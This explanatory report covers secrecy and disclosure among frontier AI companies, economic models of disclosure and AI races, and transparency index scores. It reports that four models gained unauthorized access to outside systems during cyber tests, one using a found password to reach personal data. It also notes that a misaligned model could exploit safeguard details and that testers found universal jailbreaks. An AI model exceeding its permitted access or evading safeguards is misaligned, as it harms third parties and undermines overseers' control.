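# Secrecy and information sharing among AI companies, and their effects on safety and oversight

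## What AI companies know that others do not, and why they keep it back

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the largest. The company's staff have often worked with a new model for weeks or months before outsiders can use it, and they know what went into it, what it can do and how it goes wrong. The company publishes some of this knowledge, usually in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. It may privately tell governments and outside testers somewhat more, and it keeps the rest internal.

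AI developers know much more about their work than the people who must judge or regulate them, which economists call an information asymmetry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, treats this asymmetry as an obstacle to good policy in its own right. Even if researchers understood AI systems perfectly, legislators would often not know what data a company had used or how its model had done on internal tests.

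### Six kinds of information

A company's training methods include the data and how the company gathered and processed it, the algorithms, and the amount of computing used. Much of this is a trade secret, meaning commercially valuable information that the law protects as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Companies therefore have a reason not to publish a method, since doing so permanently ends the protection. But training data strongly shapes how a model behaves, so an auditor who does not know the data has a harder time judging the model's safety.

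Capability information covers what a model can do, including abilities its maker would prefer it lacked, such as breaking into computer networks. Safety findings cover how a model fails, including whether it deceives its testers and how easily users can persuade it to ignore its safeguards.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes incidents as undesired or unexpected behavior that causes harm or could cause it. Anthropic gave prospective investors an example in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that four of the company's models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them had used a password it found to get administrator access and reach an individual's personal information.

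An internal-only model is an unreleased model that a company uses for its own research or other work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) studies a slightly wider group that includes released models doing sensitive work inside the company. Models used internally write code, generate training data and evaluate other models, so a flaw in one could pass into its successors. Outsiders mostly cannot see this work.

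The last kind of information concerns suppliers and inputs, such as the chips, data centers, cloud services and data a company uses to build its product. Mills put Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, while the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated roughly $800 billion from the same filing. A regulator might want such figures to see how far the industry depends on a few suppliers, while a competitor might use them to guess the size of the company's next model.

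### Five audiences

A company can share any of this with rivals, governments, outside evaluators (organizations that test its models or its safety practices), business customers or the public, and these groups want different things. Brundage and colleagues imagine a customer who wants proof that a translation system keeps sensitive documents private, a regulator who has to trace the steps that led to an accident, and a developer who wonders whether its competitors are cutting corners.

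A fact that helps one audience can hurt the company when another audience learns it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement could prompt the software's maintainers to start repairs, but rivals could also learn from it that Anthropic had a model able to find such vulnerabilities. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, builds a formal model of this problem, in which the laboratories with the most valuable lead stay silent more often. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed any rival's plans.

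Companies can respond by giving some audiences more detail than others. In its safety framework, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reserves the right to redact what it publishes and says it "may" give unredacted versions to government agencies and vetted testers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked xAI down for that "may". Charnock and colleagues recommend a firmer version, in which the public gets general summaries, regulators get details, as do third parties under confidentiality agreements, and facts about a new model's lineage become public after a short delay. This addresses worries about rivals fairly well. It helps less when a company is worried about the regulator, and Charnock and colleagues accept that no form of reporting removes that worry entirely.

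### Reasons to withhold

The most obvious reason for secrecy is to protect a lead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe what the first company to a technology can gain, including customers who find it costly to switch and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. They add that latecomers have an offsetting advantage because they can avoid much of the leader's research by copying. But latecomers can copy only what they can find out, which gives the leader another reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues point out that figures on how a company divides its computing power could reveal a new training run well before release, and that a visible shift toward internal research could push competitors to speed up their own. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic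 and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

The risk of lawsuits and regulation gives a company a reason to withhold bad news. After an accident, a published finding that the model was dangerous becomes evidence that the company knew. An admission that models work for long stretches with little human oversight may lead regulators to intervene. Speaking about risk in general can also hurt a company politically. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

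The legal motive probably leads companies to hide ordinary failures more than catastrophic risks. A company cannot pay out more than it has, and Askell and colleagues note that this may lead it to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

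Concern for reputation, like fear of liability, gives companies a reason to keep incidents back. Brundage and colleagues observed that AI developers have an incentive by default to report mainly good outcomes, and that a company that shares its incidents when others do not is the only one whose reputation suffers. Reputation matters more when a company is about to sell shares. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and a week later stated in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had applied to list on the Nasdaq exchange. OpenAI had put off its own listing in September, as Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*.

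A stock market listing also forces companies to disclose facts. US securities law lets investors sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its prospectus, so silence that was prudent before the listing can become expensive afterward. Anthropic spent about 90 of its filing's roughly 300 pages on dangers that could hurt its "reputation and brand", its business and its results, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills called those pages unusually candid, and Axios counted 69,800 words of risk factors against 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Mowshowitz found that Anthropic was playing the danger down and trying to sound like a normal company. The word count is weak evidence of candor, since lawyers write risk factors to head off lawsuits. A reader learns more from the specific admissions, such as the four models that got into other organizations'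 systems, than from general sentences about threats to humanity.

Preventing theft is a reason for secrecy that is easier to defend publicly. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A company therefore has good reason not to disclose where it stores the weights and who can access them. It also has good reason to keep the inner workings of its safeguards secret, because attackers could study them to find ways around them. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, could also use this information to get around the safeguards.

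AI companies also withhold information because they fear spreading dangerous knowledge. A risk that arises from the spread of true information, such as the details of a security weakness, is called an information hazard. Concern about such risks led OpenAI to release its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and share it early with only a few research partners. For the same reason, when Anthropic published the news about Mythos Preview in April 2026, it sent the details of unrepaired flaws through coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public.

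These motives are hard to tell apart from outside. xAI's framework lists public safety, national security and intellectual property together as grounds for redaction, so a reader would need to see the missing passage to know which applied. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study for the state's governor, lists five interests commonly set against transparency: privacy, security, trade secrets, free expression and innovation. It concludes that the industry is not at the "Pareto frontier", the point past which a company could disclose more only by sacrificing some of these interests. Very little of the information is personal, and companies already produce much of it for their own use, which is a good answer to complaints about privacy and paperwork. It is less convincing as an answer to the worry about rivals, because information that is easy to hand over can still help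 them catch up.

### Reasons to share

Secrecy makes a company hard to trust. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the AI industry, or even the safety advocates who come from inside it. Brundage and colleagues compare the problem with air travel, where passengers board an aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep it safe, and hardly at all because of the manufacturer's publicity. On this view, a company earns trust by sharing information that others can check, and sharing bad news earns more trust than sharing good news.

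Sharing may also help companies recruit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that they compete for researchers with ever-larger pay packages, and Askell and colleagues observe that technology workers care about the social effects of what they build. Publishing safety work shows candidates what they would be joining and lets researchers maintain their reputation in the field. This motive is mostly inferred, and there is less evidence for it than for the others.

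Sharing for common defense is easier to document. An attacker who gets past one company's safeguards can try the same method on another's. In 2023 leading developers promised the White House to work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to get around safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reproduces the wording of that pledge. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which sharing worked. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to unpublished versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's traffic for dangerous content. The testers found "universal jailbreaks", each of which defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the results to strengthen their defenses.

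A company that informs lawmakers also gains influence over the laws they write. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), ABC News asked what the two companies stood to gain from their warnings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 both companies published calls for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for stock market listings within two weeks. This could be hypocrisy, or it could mean that the companies would accept a limit on everyone but not one on themselves alone. The second view fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, which is that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with nearly the access of an employee) whatever other companies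 do, but wants further restraint to bind the whole industry.

That last position is based on a wish for assurance that rivals are taking the same precautions. A company can hardly ask rivals for that information without sharing some about itself.

### What a race does to both

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, begin with an ordinary market for safe products. Buyers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one pay less for the dangerous one, so manufacturers invest in safety. This mechanism fails for AI in several ways. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model any more than passengers can inspect aviation software. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor method if a failure may be irreversible. Regulators who cannot measure the risk will be too strict or too lax. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, so their losses do not show up in its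 sales.

Because neural networks are hard to interpret, AI companies may not fully understand their own systems and can be wrongly confident in them. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, that it could lose sight of parts of its own operations, and that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are may decline. Disclosure can therefore close only part of the gap in outsiders' knowledge, since companies can share only what they know.

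Competition makes this worse. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that trims its safety work to move faster improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to trim as well. Askell and colleagues write the choice as a game between two companies. Let *p* be one company's estimate of the chance that the other will be careful. Its payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone cuts corners and *d* if both do. Care is the better choice when

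*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

In an invented example, a company receives a payoff of 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 0 if only it is careful, 8 if only it cuts corners, and 4 if both cut corners. The company should be careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be, so information that makes it more confident in the rival can change its decision. If the payoff for cutting corners alone rises from 8 to 12, cutting corners is the better choice whatever the rival does, and openness cannot help until fines, liability or customers make carelessness less profitable. Nobody has measured which of these cases describes the AI industry. The analysis also assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, and it treats companies as pure profit-seekers, which Askell and colleagues call a kind of worst case.

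As the race gets closer, AI developers have more reason to keep secrets and more reason to learn their rivals' secrets, and they most want to learn what their rivals have most reason to hide. A leaked method does more damage when the nearest competitor is weeks behind and can use it at once. Knowing that competitor's precautions is also more useful, since a careless competitor could overtake a careful company with one release.

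Other industries have found ways around this. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American operators set up and paid for a private inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) cites it as an example. Askell and colleagues suggest that it has done better than a similar program in the chemical industry because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. Such sharing would be harder for AI companies in one respect. Most American nuclear operators of that time were local monopolies, so competitors gained little from a frank inspection report. A frontier developer that shared its results in the same way would show its weak points to companies that sell to the same customers.

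## Formal models of disclosure and racing

Economists have modeled when a company will volunteer what it knows about its own product. Researchers who study AI and arms races have modeled how competitors behave as they learn more about each other. The race models reach opposite conclusions about openness, mostly because they differ in a few assumptions that are hard to check.

### Why silence should unravel

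Suppose buyers would pay between $0 and $100 for an AI model, depending on how safe it is, with every value in that range equally likely. The company has tested its model and knows the value, but buyers do not. It can publish the result or keep quiet, but it cannot publish a false one.

If AI models' values were spread evenly between $0 and $100 and no company published its test results, buyers would pay the average, $50. A company whose model is worth $80 would lose $30, so it publishes, and so does every other company above $50. Buyers then know that a silent company's model is worth between $0 and $50, and they pay $25. Companies between $25 and $50 now have a reason to publish, which lowers the price buyers pay silent companies to $12.50, and so on until only the company with the worst model has nothing to gain by publishing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure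 about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) set out this argument, which economists call unraveling. If it held for AI companies, disclosure laws would be largely unnecessary, because buyers would treat a missing test result as a bad one.

The argument needs buyers who can tell a true report from a false one and who think hard about what silence means. It also needs disclosure to cost nothing. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, dropped that last condition. Say that publishing costs the company $20 because rivals learn something useful from the report. Let *t* be the value at which a company is indifferent between speaking and silence. Silent companies then lie between 0 and *t* and are worth *t*/2 on average, so

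*t* − 20 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 40.

Companies below $40 stay silent permanently, and buyers pay them $20. The harm from rivals is real in this example, yet every silent company is worse than every company that speaks. A company can therefore truthfully blame its rivals for its silence, and buyers can still be right to value it less. Silence is weaker evidence that a company is worse if the harm from rivals differs between companies, since it may then be a sign of a valuable lead, as in Ding's model.

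Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, kept disclosure free but let buyers doubt whether the company had anything to disclose. A company with a bad result can then hide among companies that never ran the test. If a share *q* of companies has no result, those with results publish only above

100 × √*q* / (1 + √*q*).

With one company in nine untested, results below $25 stay hidden. With one in a hundred untested, the cutoff is still about $9.

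Dye's condition is easier to check against real companies, and easier to change. A company could list every test it ran on a model without giving the results, and buyers would then know which results were missing. Verrecchia's cost is harder to observe because usually only the company knows how much a report would help its rivals. The cost probably varies by subject. A competitor learns little about how to build a better model from a finding that a model flatters its users, but a test of how well a model breaks into computer networks measures a capability as well as a danger.

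### Testing less in order to know less

*Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) showed that a law requiring companies to publish what they find can backfire, because a company can avoid publishing by not looking.

Take the same range of values, but let the company decide whether to test at all. Under a duty to disclose, an untested model sells for $50, and a tested one sells for whatever the test shows, which is also $50 on average. The company has paid for the test and gained nothing. Under voluntary disclosure it can publish a good result and bury a bad one. Half the time the result is above $50, and $75 on average. The other half of the time the company keeps quiet and still gets $50. Testing now brings in $62.50 on average, so the company will pay up to $12.50 for a test. (Once buyers suspect that silent companies have tested, silence pays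 less, and the reason to test grows.)

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that mandatory disclosure is better for information companies already have, but that companies gather more information when they may keep it to themselves. Either effect can be larger. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same result under strict liability, where a company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was, and so gains nothing by hiding the risk. AI companies do not fit this exception well because the worst harms could exceed what they could pay.

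The result assumes that companies test only to impress buyers. AI developers also test to fix their models and to keep large customers, and they would still have those reasons under a duty to disclose. Requiring companies to test as well as publish would remove much of the problem, at least for dangers that lawmakers can name in advance. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a disclosure law has reduced testing, because they would need to know which tests companies chose not to run.

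### A race in which knowledge makes things worse

In the models so far, rivals matter only because they make disclosure less attractive. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models several rival teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

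Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much capability counts toward a team's score. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to that score, so a weak team can win through recklessness when µ is small but usually not when it is large.

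Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

*No team knows any team's capability, including its own.* If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s·e* to it, so its expected gain is *s·e*·ε/µ. Its expected loss is ε/2, because it had a one-half chance of winning anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(2*e*), so teams choose that level of safety, or full safety if that number exceeds 1.

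*Each team knows only its own capability.* A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), again with a ceiling of 1, so less capable teams take more risk.

*When both teams know each other's capability*, only the gap Δ between them matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the laggard must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most *s* − Δ, while losing to the leader is worth (1 − *e*)·*s*. The laggard has no incentive to do this as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. If the teams are equally capable, that limit is zero, which means no precautions.

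To get the overall chance of disaster, one averages over all the capabilities the teams might have drawn. Two sets of values give quite different rankings:

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, µ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

Individual races in the left-hand column show why more knowledge can hurt. Two strong teams with capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7 would each be careful if they knew only their own capability, and the risk would be 10 percent. If they learn that they are almost level, the leader's safety drops to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. But when the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2, public knowledge of them cuts the risk from 40 percent to zero, because the leader knows it is far enough ahead to be careful.

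The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* states that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other. In the paper's formulas, however, more information can also reduce the danger, as the right-hand column shows and as Armstrong and colleagues later acknowledge. When capability counts for little, even the strongest possible team takes risks if it doesn't know its rival's capability, whereas a known capability gap of 0.5 is enough for complete safety.

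Adding teams always increases the danger when teams know nobody's strength, including their own, or when they know everybody's. When teams know only their own strength, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent if µ = 1, but lowers it from 3 percent to just over 1 percent if µ = 5. The risk falls when µ = 5 because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

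Most of these results depend on the race having a single finish line, the winner taking everything, and only the winner posing a danger. The current AI market does not fit these assumptions, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell competing models at the same time, and any of those models could do harm. The assumptions might fit some later step, such as the development of the first system able to improve itself quickly, but nobody can check that in advance. An outsider can count the teams but has no obvious way to measure enmity or µ.

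### Adding luck to the race

Armstrong and colleagues let the slightest lead in score decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of their set-up, with two states in place of AI teams, but add luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, then the chance that state 1 wins is

exp(*m·k*₁) / (exp(*m·k*₁) + exp(*m·k*₂)).

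The parameter *m* sets how much a lead affects who wins. At *m* = 0, each team has an even chance of winning, whatever its lead. A lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time at *m* = 5, 73 percent at *m* = 10 and more than 99 percent at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate a race with strong enmity (0.9) and capabilities between 0 and 1.44. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, private knowledge is more dangerous, though all states take full precautions when luck decides nearly everything. Competitors who know they are level gain most from cutting corners in a decisive race, so they also have the most reason to stop when doing so no longer helps much. A weak competitor who doesn't know its rival's capability keeps taking risks at lower values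 of *m*. Complete ignorance, including of one's own capability, is never more dangerous than private knowledge, but it is hardly a practical policy.

A good deal therefore depends on the value of *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), links *m* to computing power. If progress comes mainly from running known algorithms on more chips, the current gap between leader and laggard is likely to decide the race, whereas luck matters more if progress depends on finding new algorithms. One could test this by checking how well companies' computing budgets predict the later ranking of their models. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that *m* is hard to quantify, and they infer it in past races from how certain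 the participants sounded.

In another version of the model, the loser can cause a disaster as well as the winner. Each side then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and spends less on safety, and the risk rises regardless of what the two sides know. This version is closer to a market in which several companies release powerful models every year.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give one historical example for each combination of public or private knowledge and large or small gap, so their evidence is suggestive but thin. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile program, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, while it had 40 itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race that honest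 figures might have prevented. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, which suggests that accurate information does not always stop a race that has already begun.

In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that leading AI companies regularly published capability results and still invested heavily in safety research, contrary to what the 2013 model would predict. This is some evidence for a less decisive race, though outsiders could not see what precautions the companies had skipped. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

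Neither paper varies what competitors know about each other's precautions. In equilibrium, competitors already predict one another's safety levels correctly, and only their knowledge of capabilities changes between conditions. The danger that Armstrong and colleagues found is therefore a reason for caution about publishing capabilities, but little reason to withhold safety practices. In the game from Askell and colleagues, the information that mattered was about a rival's precautions.

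### When sharing leaves the odds alone

Competitors may also share the research itself. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, Strevens (2017) asks why scientists would share when the first to make a discovery gets all the credit. Strevens shows that if sharing speeds up every team in the same proportion, each team finishes sooner and its chance of finishing first stays the same.

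For example, suppose one team would need a year on average to make a discovery and another would need two years, with discoveries arriving at random at a steady rate. The faster team has a two-thirds chance of being first, and the first discovery comes after eight months on average. If sharing halves both teams' average times, the faster team still has a two-thirds chance, and the average wait falls to four months. But if sharing cuts both teams' average times to six months, the faster team's chance drops to one-half, so it would rather not share.

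This gives companies a reason to share safety research more freely than methods for building stronger models, because sharing safety research is less likely to change who wins. But the two overlap. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Strevens relies on an agreement among the competitors to share. Heesen, in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, argues that scientists will often share without one, since they get credit for partial results and lose it if someone else publishes first. His argument holds when the early stages of a project get at least as much credit, relative to their difficulty, as the later ones. An AI company earns most of its money from the finished product, so Heesen's mechanism is probably a better explanation of why individual researchers want to publish than of what their employers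 allow.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might still share capability research if it got something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, studies a bargain modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power in return.

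In the model, two states do research period by period. Each discovery brings immediate benefits, but research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. An unknown number of discoveries leads to a transformative AI, which ends the race. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

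Offering a laggard cash to stay out of the race would often fail in cases where sharing knowledge works. A leader who paid cash would pull further ahead every year, and would stop paying once the laggard could no longer catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume the race, and that threat keeps the leader from breaking the deal.

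Whether the laggard races depends heavily on how far behind it is. If ordinary discoveries bring only modest benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, with or without a deal. When those benefits are larger and the stakes of winning are high, a deal may hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's worked examples, it holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a fair chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader sees too little threat to make a deal worthwhile. If ordinary discoveries bring even larger benefits, a deal fails whatever the gap.

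Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can work even with imperfect monitoring. They argue that a leader can usually hide its progress only by not profiting from it. This is doubtful for AI companies, though it may be true of products, because an AI company can use an internal-only model to speed up its next round of research. Outsiders could roughly estimate the gap between companies from the models on sale, but a bargain that works at a gap of two and fails at one or three requires a more precise estimate. Companies would also face a legal obstacle, since a leader that pays a competitor to leave part of a market risks an antitrust case.

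### Racing for a prize of negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company must divide limited money and chips between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe rises.

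When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they also race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, whereas with fewer companies they expect to gain from achieving it. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner's prize is worth 1, a catastrophe costs every company 3, and the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent. The winner's expected result is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. A company that stays out still suffers any catastrophe, so its expected result is −0.9. A company that joins with a one-in-five chance of winning expects −0.76, so it does better by joining if its entry barely changes the risk. Asked why companies would race on such terms, Dziuda answered, "Because other firms are racing," in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

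The effect of extra resources reverses at the same critical number of companies. When there are few companies, giving each more resources can make AGI safer, because part of them goes into precautions, but when there are many, extra resources add to the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore improve safety if many companies are competing and reduce it if only a few are.

A company that can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety should lead its competitors to slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. An announcement alone would not convince competitors, who would need to see how the company divides its resources, and this is among the information companies most want to keep from rivals. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support regulation for the same reason, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure on each of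 them.

The assumption that new entrants divide a fixed pool of resources can be checked. If another competitor attracts new investment to the industry, the total grows and the comparison changes. Outsiders can see roughly how many companies there are and how much they spend, but mostly not how much goes into safety.

### Hidden models and mutual restraint

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study companies that can react to each other over time, and reach nearly the opposite conclusion about openness from the 2013 paper. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI models. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a company can improve its model. Whenever the better model is ahead of safety knowledge, the companies risk a disaster that ends both their profits. Pacing means holding capability back, here to the speed at which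 safety knowledge advances.

Companies only race when the danger is low, and can pace even without watching each other when it is high enough. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing depends on each company's threat to race if it sees the other start racing. This threat deters less when progress is hidden. If a new model becomes visible only on release, after a delay *L*, a cheating company can race for that long before its rival responds, and build a lead of *L*·(1 − *g*) that it keeps.

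Fudenberg and Koh's formulas yield a limit on the delay. Take profit that grows at rate 2 with a company's own capability and falls at rate 1 with its rival's, a discount rate of 3 and *g* = 0.5, values that they use in one of their illustrations, and add a constant disaster rate of 0.75 whenever capability is ahead of safety. Relative to its starting profit, a company that paces forever earns

1 / (3 − 0.5 × (2 − 1)) = 0.40.

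A company that breaks away earns 0.36 if its rival notices at once, and 0.44 if the rival never notices. Breaking away and pacing are equally good when the rival notices after a delay of about 0.27, where 1 is the time a company at full speed takes to add one unit of capability. With a longer delay, breaking away is the better choice and pacing collapses. The longest delay at which pacing holds is 0.61 if the disaster rate is 0.9, but only 0.09 if the rate is 0.6. These figures do not translate into months, but in the model, even a short period of secrecy can make breaking away the better choice when the danger is moderate.

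The 2013 paper and this one differ on openness because the race in the older model happens only once, so a team that learns its rival is level can only respond by cutting corners. In the newer model, knowing a rival's progress lets a company see that the rival is keeping to the slower pace, so it can safely do the same. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium however long or short the delay.

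They also assume that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. In practice a company can use it for research right away, so the temptation to hide progress is probably stronger than their numbers imply. The delay between a company's first use of a model and the date when others learn what it can do is easier to check than most quantities in these models, and a company could report it without describing how it built anything. Such a report might still prompt rivals to speed up, as Charnock and colleagues warned, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model the fear of that reaction keeps each company from breaking away.

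## What companies publish about their models, from GPT-4 to 2026

Until 2023, leading AI developers usually published how they had built their language models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, or weights), its architecture, and the computing and mix of text used to train it. OpenAI released the earlier GPT-2 in stages, but still published a paper describing its size and design. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote in 2022 that it had trained its Chinchilla model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), that was the largest training set anyone had reported.

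### What the GPT-4 report left out

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) broke with this practice. OpenAI said in a few lines that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the usual design for language models, trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It gave no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

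OpenAI did not say which reason applied to which omission. Competition could explain every item on the list, since rivals could have used all of them. Safety is harder to apply, because knowing what hardware OpenAI used doesn't help anyone misuse GPT-4. The safety reason makes more sense if OpenAI was worried that a less careful developer would build an equally capable model, but then safety and competition are both reasons to hide the same facts.

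The omissions also made OpenAI's evidence harder to use. OpenAI showed that it could predict some of GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. This matters for safety because developers want to know what a model can do before they build it. But the charts set GPT-4's computing at 1 and showed the smaller models as fractions of it, so readers could see the trend but not how much computing any model used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, answered "We just teach it not to hallucinate" when asked how the company had made GPT-4 less prone to making things up (Fortune, 2023).

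OpenAI published much more about how GPT-4 behaved. It gave results on dozens of exams and attached a long system card on risks such as disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity. It also admitted that part of a public test set had accidentally been included in the training data, and left those results out. With later models, OpenAI usually continued to publish test results while keeping secret how it built them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) found these models' documentation scattered across system cards, launch posts and product pages.

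### Measuring the trend

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, with one point for each yes. A foundation model is a large model that other products build on, and each company's score is based on its flagship model. About a third of the questions cover what goes into the model, such as data, labor and computing. Another third cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and the rest cover its distribution and use. Two researchers score every question separately and discuss any disagreement, and the company can then contest the result. Because the index measures only disclosure, a company that revealed it paid its data workers badly would still earn the point for wages.

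| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 |

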